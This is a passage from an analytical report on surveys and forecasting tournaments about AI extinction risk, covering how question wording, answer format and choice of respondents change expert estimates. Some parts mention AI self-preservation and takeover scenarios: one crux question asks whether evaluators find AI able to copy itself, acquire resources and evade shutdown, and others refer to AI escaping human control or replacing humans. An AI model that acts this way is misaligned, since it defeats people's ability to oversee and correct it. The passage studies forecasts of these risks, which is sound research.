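On either reading, most of the disagreement over AGI and extinction by 2100 remained, and it was mainly about what AGI would do rather than whether it would come. Astral Codex Ten likewise interprets the forecasts as showing that both groups thought AGI likely by 2100. The superforecasters' low figure for transformative AI suggests that they were picturing a less powerful kind of AGI. McCluskey guesses that about half of the disagreement he saw came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. Many of the superforecasters he argued with saw recent advances as the latest round of hype, and his main success was with someone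 who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect.

The ratios are smaller when the deadline is 2200, which may mean that some superforecasters expected a disaster to take longer rather than thinking it almost impossible.

General pessimism may also have played a part. The institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. The experts were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters about risks other than AI. The nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure and almost the same ratio as for AI. So the disagreement over AI extinction can't be due only to something specific to AI or the people who study it. Specialists in any danger may understand it better than outsiders, or they may have chosen their field because they were already worried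 about it.

The groups' forecasts were closest on questions where they could judge from past events. According to Astral Codex Ten, they largely agreed on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an attack by AI, where two sensible people can choose different precedents and neither can show that the other's is wrong. A forecaster's starting estimate will be low if they compare AI with earlier technologies that were oversold, and high if they compare it with the arrival of a more capable species. Hearing the opposing argument again doesn't give either side a strong reason to change which precedent they use.

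In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute went back to a few of the forecasters, and most kept their original estimates. It has since held a more focused debate among 22 people who disagreed about the risk. It has also scored the tournament's early questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between a person's accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

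## What later forecasting studies found about experts and forecasters

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters weren't very worried about AI because nobody had properly explained the case for worry to them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this by bringing together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger and paying them to work out why. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

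When the institute scored the tournament's short-range forecasts, it found that AI had advanced faster than either group expected, and that the superforecasters had underestimated its progress more than the experts had.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe the 2023 project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to put that chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved the experts in this group.

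The institute chose participants for their opposing views, so their medians don't show what experts or superforecasters in general believe. The project is useful mainly for showing why people on each side hold their views.

In this project, "existential catastrophe" meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

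| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where they had to summarize each other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind.

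Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, rather than because of anything the sceptics had said.

At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched what the other side had written for itself. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main reason the two sides disagreed. The medians were still 1% and 32% when the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, so the disagreement was not just about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

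### Questions that might change their minds

The participants' main task was to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. The participants and the institute came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four questions. They estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. All but one of the questions had a deadline around 2030.

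The table gives median answers for some of these questions. *Alignment* means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend them to have.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: sceptics | Chance of the event: concerned | Risk estimate if it happens: sceptics | Risk estimate if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
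| The median superforecaster from the tournament gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
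| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 10% | 80% | 0.1% | 21% |

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people who already thought like them would change their minds. If alignment researchers became less worried, the median sceptic would not change their estimate, while the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%. This can be reasonable, because if someone whose judgement you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too.

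Some popular subjects of debate were not useful as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate of the risk after learning whether the US economy grew by 4% a year, or whether the government made testing compulsory.

The most promising question for bringing the two sides together was the first in the table, about evaluations like those done by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, but it would close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair.

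If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, her current estimate equals the average of the estimates she might hold after a crux is resolved, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. This limits how much she can expect any crux to change her estimate. For example, if she puts the risk at 0.1%, she can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it above 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of two participants whose risk estimates started 22.7 percentage points apart. The concerned participant, alias Yael, put the risk at 22.9% and the chance of the METR finding at 31.5%. Yael's risk estimate would rise to 30.5% with the finding and fall to 19.4% without it. The sceptic, Blake, gave the finding a 15% chance, and Blake's risk estimate would stay close to 0.2% either way. The gap between them would therefore widen to about 30 points with the finding and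 narrow to about 19 without it.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated an expected gap by weighting those two results using a compromise of 22% between Yael's and Blake's odds. They report 21.5 points, 5.35% less than at the start, though their published, rounded forecasts give about 21.7. Using Yael's odds alone, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points. It shrinks only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely, so the expected convergence comes mostly from the chance that Yael is wrong about the next few years.

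Rosenberg and colleagues also picked the best question for each individual. For the median concerned participant, even that question was worth only about 5% as much as knowing the final outcome, and for the median sceptic it was worth about 10%. There may be better questions that nobody thought of, but the evidence available by 2030 may be of little use for forecasting 2100.

The answers were also not very stable. When the concerned group spent ten minutes forecasting the risk after two separate disasters in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people, their median estimate was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, which is below where they had started. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates that spring because of the attention AI was getting from policymakers.

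### The disagreement that remained

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed far more about what would follow. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

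In follow-up interviews and written comments, sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might stay hard for a long time, as they have with self-driving cars. An AI would need advanced robots to gain control of physical resources, and the robots could take longer to build. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

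The groups' forecasts were closer when the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
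| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each median was calculated separately.) Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, but the agreement in the last row is easy to overstate. That row counts both a thousand years of widespread misery and the death of everyone, so two people can give the same total while fearing very different outcomes. The medians for AI intentionally causing human extinction by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%.

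Rosenberg and colleagues also think the groups reason differently about the future in general. As in the tournament, the sceptics started from the precedent that most change is slow, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps.

Both sides agreed that a long chain of specific events is unlikely, but sceptics thought extinction would require such a chain, while concerned people thought survival would. Each side treated the other outcome as the default. If an outcome needs five independent events, each with a 60% chance, its probability is about 8%. A sceptic who thinks extinction needs five such events would therefore put the risk at about 8%, while a concerned person who thinks survival needs five would put it at about 92%.

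Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary questioned whether this is a difference in worldview. One wrote that nobody can tell without knowing whether the concerned participants also trust long theoretical arguments on subjects other than AI. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, while the other side can point to the historical record. That could plausibly explain some of the difference, and the project can't rule it out because it covered only AI.

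### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It presumably reaches 172 by counting different dates and outcomes within the original 59 questions separately. The scored questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology.

Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

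On AI, however, the experts had been less wrong. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
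| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2022 the superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal there in 2035, and the experts expected 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

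Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on the climate questions, although they had been more accurate on AI. Experts expected the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, so some of their success on AI may come from a general tendency to expect a lot from their own field.

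Combining people's answers helped more than choosing between the groups. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median also beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, but it did not beat a rule that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen, which favoured such rules.

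### Does short-range accuracy say anything about 2100?

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the scored questions with their forecasts of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, meaning that more accurate participants were about as worried as the others.

This result arose partly because the groups of participants barely differed in overall accuracy and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. Being right about the price of hydrogen, for example, is little evidence of insight into whether machines might escape human control.

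The AI questions alone look more favourable to the experts. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the three test scores between 2.2 and 3.5 times. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. The true figure is much smaller because the same advances in language models lie behind all four results, but the evidence still points towards the experts' view.

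This evidence concerns how fast AI improves, but the two sides disagreed mainly about what powerful AI would do. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the ten-minute questions was whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's medians were 20% and 24%, so AI's success would, if anything, have slightly reassured them. An Olympiad medal is a different achievement, but both groups had said in advance that success in mathematics would hardly affect their view of the danger.

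More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The answer could be another strong test of their views on the pace of AI. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, the forecasts of catastrophe by that date will be almost useless for comparing the groups, because both thought it very unlikely.

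### The 2026 expert panel

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of the same people over three years. It started with more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to represent the United States.

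This is a much broader group of experts than the 32 AI specialists in the tournament. In the first three rounds, the different kinds of expert gave similar forecasts about AI progress and its effects. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

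| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow, expert median | If progress is rapid, expert median |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold difference between the scenarios, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

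The event and dates are the same as in the 2022 tournament, where the AI experts' medians were 0.35%, 5% and 12%. But those forecasts weren't conditional on the pace of AI, so no column in the table is directly comparable with them. If every panel member thinks the risk is highest in the rapid scenario and lowest in the slow one, the panel's overall median for 2100 must lie between 2% and 10%, below the 12% from 2022. That wouldn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups of experts are so different.

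The two columns also can't be averaged into a single forecast. In 2025 the institute asked panel members what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23% for rapid progress, 28% for slow progress, and the rest for a scenario in between. Those are predictions of a vote, and a person who expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario might think it has a much higher or lower chance of coming true.

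The institute's summary gives medians for this catastrophe only for experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters are still less worried than experts. It compares all three groups on a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power systems. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts here, but a person could expect an event of this size within a few years and still think that AI will almost certainly never kill a tenth of humanity.

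## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Experts' estimates depend on what counts as a disaster. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, but only a 1% to 5% chance, depending on the pace of AI progress, of one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The surveys also differ in their deadlines, the causes they name, whether they assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the answer format.

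### Five differences between the questions

| Question | Outcome | Deadline | Cause | Assumes HLMI | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP metasurvey | At least as bad as all-out nuclear war | This century | Decisions made by AI systems | No | Agree or disagree |
| AI Impacts, HLMI-value | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | None | HLMI, by any route | Yes | 100% divided among five outcomes |
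| GovAI 2019 | Same as HLMI-value | None | HLMI, by any route | Yes, mostly with a lower bar for HLMI | 100% divided among five outcomes |
| AI Impacts, general | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Any advances in AI | No | One percentage |
| AI Impacts, control | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Human inability to control AI | No | One percentage |
| AI Impacts, hundred-year | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | Any advances in AI | No | One percentage |
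| Tournament, catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | AI | No | One percentage per date |
| Tournament, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | AI | No | One percentage per date |

A more severe outcome should get a lower probability. In the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. The outcome AI Impacts asked about is harder to place on this scale, because AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability its respondents put on literal extinction and how much on other terrible outcomes. It sees some evidence that the share for extinction is low, because some respondents wrote in about other risks. Its figures should therefore be higher than they would be for extinction alone.

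A deadline can only lower a probability, since it rules out disasters that come later. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 more than thirty times as high as the chance of one by 2030. But in AI Impacts' 2023 round, a hundred-year limit made little difference. The mean was 14.4% with the limit (about 660 answers) and 16.2% without it (1,321 answers), a gap that could well be chance. Respondents may expect most of the danger to come within a century. They may also have overlooked the limit, since each person saw only one version of the question. The tournament's participants were less likely to overlook a deadline because they gave forecasts for all three dates.

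Asking about fewer causes should also lower the estimates. AI Impacts' general question covers any way AI could lead to disaster, including terrorists using AI to design a virus. The NLP statement covers only decisions made by AI systems, which arguably excludes that case because the terrorists make the decisions. Yet the control question drew higher answers than the general one, even though it is narrower, perhaps because people find a disaster more believable when they are told how it could happen.

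In 2023, 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome a chance of 10% or more when the question assumed that HLMI exists, compared with between 44% and 48% when it did not. Everyone who completed that round answered both kinds of question, so at least 6% of respondents gave a higher answer without the assumption. Anyone who thinks that HLMI might never arrive and that weaker AI is less dangerous should give a lower answer without it.

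A few respondents may have feared AI that falls short of HLMI, or thought that disempowerment needn't be "extremely bad". The answer format is a more likely explanation. On the HLMI-value question, a moderately pessimistic respondent can put 15% on "on balance bad" and 5% on "extremely bad", and the good outcomes are also listed and need a share of the probability. The extinction questions have a single blank, so respondents have nowhere to record a milder worry.

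The way people enter a probability can also affect their answer. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that people gave 0%, 50% and 100% less often on a visual scale running from 0% to 100% than in open-ended answers, especially if they were less comfortable with numbers. A quarter of AI Impacts' respondents in 2022 gave the worst outcome a 0% chance, and some of them might have chosen a small number if they had been given a scale, though that would barely change the median.

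Two results are easier to compare when all the differences between the questions should move the answer in the same direction. AI Impacts' general question counts disempowerment as well as extinction and has no deadline, so the same person should give it a higher probability than the tournament's question about extinction by 2100. In 2022, the median was 5% for the conference authors and 3% for the tournament's AI experts. The wording could explain that gap, so the two groups may well have agreed, and the conference authors may even have been less worried.

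The NLP statement is harder to compare with the HLMI-value question. Its lower bar for severity should raise the number, but it also has a deadline, covers a narrower cause and makes no assumption about HLMI, all of which should lower it. The surveys don't show which effect is larger.

### What "plausible" could mean

In 2022, 48% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more, and 36% of NLP researchers in another survey called a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible. Together, these results don't show what percentage a researcher has in mind when calling something plausible, because the surveys asked different groups about different outcomes.

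Suppose that both groups held the same beliefs and that both questions described the same event. Line the researchers up from the most worried to the least. The people who would say "plausible" are the first 36% of the line, and the people who would give at least 10% are the first 48%. If "plausible" meant 10% or more, 48% of the NLP researchers would have agreed, so the cut-off must be higher than that. (Or it is about 10%, and people who put the chance at exactly 10% were split over whether to call it plausible.)

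The mean of AI Impacts' answers, 14%, also sets an upper limit. If 36% of people gave at least *c* per cent, and another 12% gave at least 10%, then

0.36 × c + 0.12 × 10 ≤ 14

and *c* can be at most about 35.6. On these assumptions, "plausible" means a chance of somewhere between just over 10% and a little over 35%.

That range holds only if the two events are equally likely, and they may not be. The lower limit would rise from 10% to 20% if every researcher thought the event in the NLP statement was twice as likely as AI Impacts' extremely bad outcome, and fall to 5% if they all thought it was half as likely. The two groups also came from different, though overlapping, fields, so their beliefs may have differed regardless of the wording.

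The 36% alone is even less informative. It is the share of people whose probability is at or above whatever level they consider plausible, so it depends on both their probabilities and their cut-offs, and we know neither. Two hypothetical groups of researchers show how widely the possibilities vary.

| What the group believes | What it means by "plausible" | Share who agree | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
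| 36 in 100 say 40%, the rest say 10% | At least 25% | 36% | 20.8% |
| 36 in 100 say 2%, the rest say 0.1% | At least 1% | 36% | 0.8% |

One group's mean estimate is about 26 times the other's, but a survey that asked only whether a catastrophe is plausible would report the same result for both. Real respondents also differ in how likely something must be before they call it plausible, so two people who both put the chance at 5% can give opposite answers. The NLP statement was also about what AI decisions *could* cause, and some people will agree that almost anything could happen.

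*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested 1,202 people on a scheme that ties probability words to ranges of numbers. When people saw numbers, with or without words, their interpretations matched the scheme better than when they saw words alone, and they were better at telling low probabilities from high ones. The experiment tested how people read probabilities, not how they state them, but adding numbers would work in a survey too. If Michael and colleagues had also asked each NLP researcher for a percentage, the answers would have shown the cut-off.

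Offering degrees of plausibility helps a little. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews of 103 researchers, a small convenience sample. In it, 30.4% found it "very plausible" and 33.3% "somewhat plausible" that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, so if the question had been yes-or-no, the share answering "yes" might have been anywhere from about 30% to 64%.

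### Answering in odds instead of percentages

Even when a survey asks for a number, people can give very different answers depending on the format they have to use. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%.

In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample the odds of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1 in X" chance of extinction. The median for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

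A 2% chance of extinction works out to an average of 160 million deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. A government would treat AI as an emergency if it believed the first estimate, but could reasonably ignore it if it believed the second. The typical graduate probably had no settled view that matched either number.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The examples included very rare events, which may have lowered the answers. Percentages may raise them, since people mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and elections, where the interesting numbers are between about 5 and 95. The examples probably don't explain the whole difference, because people's estimates of unlikely hazards also differ greatly between "1 in X" and "X in 100,000", and showing them other risks for comparison does little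 to reduce that gap.

Asking for odds can also distort answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing "1 in X" figures may go by the size of X, and so take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500. Survey respondents could make the same mistake and enter a large number because they think the danger is large, so the much lower answers given as odds are not necessarily closer to what respondents believe. For probabilities below 1%, the same paper suggests expected frequencies, such as 3 in every 10,000, because percentages need awkward decimals.

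These surveys don't show whether experts' answers would change in the same way, because the institute didn't try the odds format on the tournament's experts or superforecasters, and AI Impacts has always asked for percentages. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' survey, doubts that its 5% stands for something far smaller. She argues that a researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%. She also points out that many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be clumsy attempts at a tiny number.

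Grace's argument about whole numbers proves less than it seems to. The graduates could also have entered 0% or 1%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 5%, the same as the researchers'. When they answered in odds, it fell to 1 in 15 million. Grace's better evidence is that researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of very advanced AI gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those given by researchers who hadn't. If a percentage were only a first reaction that disappears once people consider other unlikely events, the people who had thought longest should have given lower ones.

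There are other reasons to expect a smaller effect among experts. Many of the tournament's experts already had a view, and superforecasters practise stating probabilities. Both groups also gave figures well below 1% for extinction by 2030 without the question format prompting them to go that low. The conference authors in the AI Impacts surveys seem more susceptible to the effect, because their answers cluster heavily on round numbers.

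But an effect much smaller than the graduates' would still matter. A tenfold drop would turn AI Impacts' median of 5% into 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100. AI Impacts could test for this by giving a random half of its next respondents the odds format, since it already randomizes which versions of its questions people get. Until someone runs that test, the level of the experts' estimates is less certain than the differences between groups who answered in the same way. The tournament's experts and superforecasters both used percentages, so the format alone can't explain the eightfold gap between them.

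### Naming one worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team at University College London that did not ask for probabilities. The survey ran in June and July 2024 and received 4,260 usable responses from people who had written AI papers. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 replies into about fifty categories, placing each reply in up to three.

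| Category | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risk, despite its prominence in the media and in policy. The team's RAI UK article goes further in its headline: "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not".

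The headline doesn't follow from the result, because asking people for their single greatest worry doesn't measure how large their other worries are. If a hundred researchers all put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%, but each worried more about something already happening, such as fake videos or lost jobs, none would name extinction in answer to the open question. The same researchers' median answer to the AI Impacts question would be 10%.

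The categories also split up what AI Impacts' general question combines. The UCL team counted existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment separately, and together they come to at most 8.4%. A fear that terrorists will use AI to make a devastating virus would probably count as malicious use, although AI Impacts' question covers that too if the result is bad enough. Most people in the malicious use category presumably had smaller crimes in mind. One wrote that they were not worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue, but about how people would deploy much more stupid AI for their own benefit.

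Open questions also favour whatever comes to mind first. The research organisation Rethink Priorities makes this point about a survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, which asked members of the public to name three possible causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of respondents in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands included AI. Many of the others may also believe AI could cause extinction but have thought of nuclear war or climate change first.

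Still, the 3.4% is hard to reconcile with the probabilities if they are taken literally. A 5% chance of human extinction means 400 million expected deaths, far more than most of the other worries on the list could plausibly cause. If researchers worried in proportion to expected deaths, existential risk would have come near the top. Perhaps people don't worry that way, or don't think much from day to day about a remote disaster with no deadline. Or perhaps many researchers who write "5%" don't believe it the way they believe AI will produce more misinformation. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, because the same people weren't asked both questions in either survey.

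Beliefs about how far AI will get seem to affect the answers. In the UCL survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Worries about existential risk or alignment appeared in 5% of the replies from people who thought it inevitable, compared with 1% from those who did not. Doubters have to set their doubts aside to answer AI Impacts' HLMI-value question, but in the UCL survey they could name hype as a worry instead, and 10% of them did.

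O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction reveals little about how varied and uncertain their views are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues in Scientific American that such questions inherently promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. He declined to fill in AI Impacts' 2023 questionnaire after reading it.

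AI Impacts responds that it asked half its respondents about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before mentioning extinction. This shows that the questionnaire covers more than extinction, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, which was to the extinction questions themselves. He is partly right, since asking about a subject draws attention to it. The open question has the opposite fault, because it misses beliefs that people hold but don't think to mention.

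### A lower bar for catastrophe

A survey with a much milder definition of catastrophe produced much higher probabilities than the tournament. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 specialists in AI risk between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own over several rounds. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk from AI. For each one they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

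Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing harm on that scale by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures.

| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophic harm within five years |
|---|---|
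| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| AI used for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, about a sixtieth of the 21.5% at the top of this table. But the tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed more than 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues point out that their own definition was much more lenient. Its death threshold was 800 times lower, and an event could also qualify without killing anyone.

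The financial threshold is lower still. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million when assessing regulations. By that standard, $100 billion is worth fewer than 10,000 lives, not a million. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that each year. Even if governments and companies took sensible precautions, the experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of being catastrophic, and inequality and unemployment 11%. These look more like forecasts of large economic costs than of mass death.

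The answer format probably raised the numbers too. An expert with no idea how bad a risk will be might spread 100 points evenly over the five levels, which puts 20% on catastrophe without a specific reason to expect one. This may be part of why the estimated chance of catastrophic harm was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including discrimination and toxic content, even with precautions. The published figures are also means, while the tournament's are medians.

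The 24 probabilities also can't be added together, because a single cyberattack might count under several of the risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen.

The Delphi study gives another reason not to read too much into the 3.4%, because it asked its panel about risk in two ways. The experts divided points to rate the severity of the risks they knew, and each also picked the three risks out of 24 that most concerned them. People relying on AI too much ranked 8th as a top concern but 20th by expected severity. The comparison isn't exact, since everyone could pick from the full list but rated only the risks in their own field. Even so, many experts can choose a risk as a top concern when those who know it best expect it to do relatively little harm.

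## Who was asked and who replied

In March 2026, people waiting for a book talk at Harvard University answered almost the same question about extinction or disempowerment that AI Impacts had asked conference authors in 2023. The audience's median was around 50%, ten times the conference authors' median, and much of that gap must come from who attended the talk.

The people who answer a survey may hold different views from the field as a whole, because of whom the organisers chose to ask or who chose to reply.

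### The lists and the response rates

| Survey | How the organisers found people | Replies | Response rate | Who is largely missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2024 | Emailed 2023 authors at six AI venues | 2,052 | 10% | Company staff who no longer publish there, authors at AI ethics conferences |
| GovAI 2019 | Emailed 2018 authors at two of those venues, plus people who had answered in 2016 | 524 | 17% | Researchers in other branches of AI |
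| NLP metasurvey | Advertised openly, aiming at 6,323 active authors | 327 | about 5% of the target group | Researchers in Asia |
| University College London (UCL) 2024 | Contacted people who had written AI papers | 4,260 | 4% | Hard to tell, since AI Impacts calls the choice of people "not transparent" |
| Tournament, AI experts | Chose from volunteers | 32 | – | People with no interest in existential risk, or no months to spare |
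| GovAI 2023 | Invited 92 specialists, probably favouring people they knew | 51 | 55% | Specialists outside the organisers' circle |
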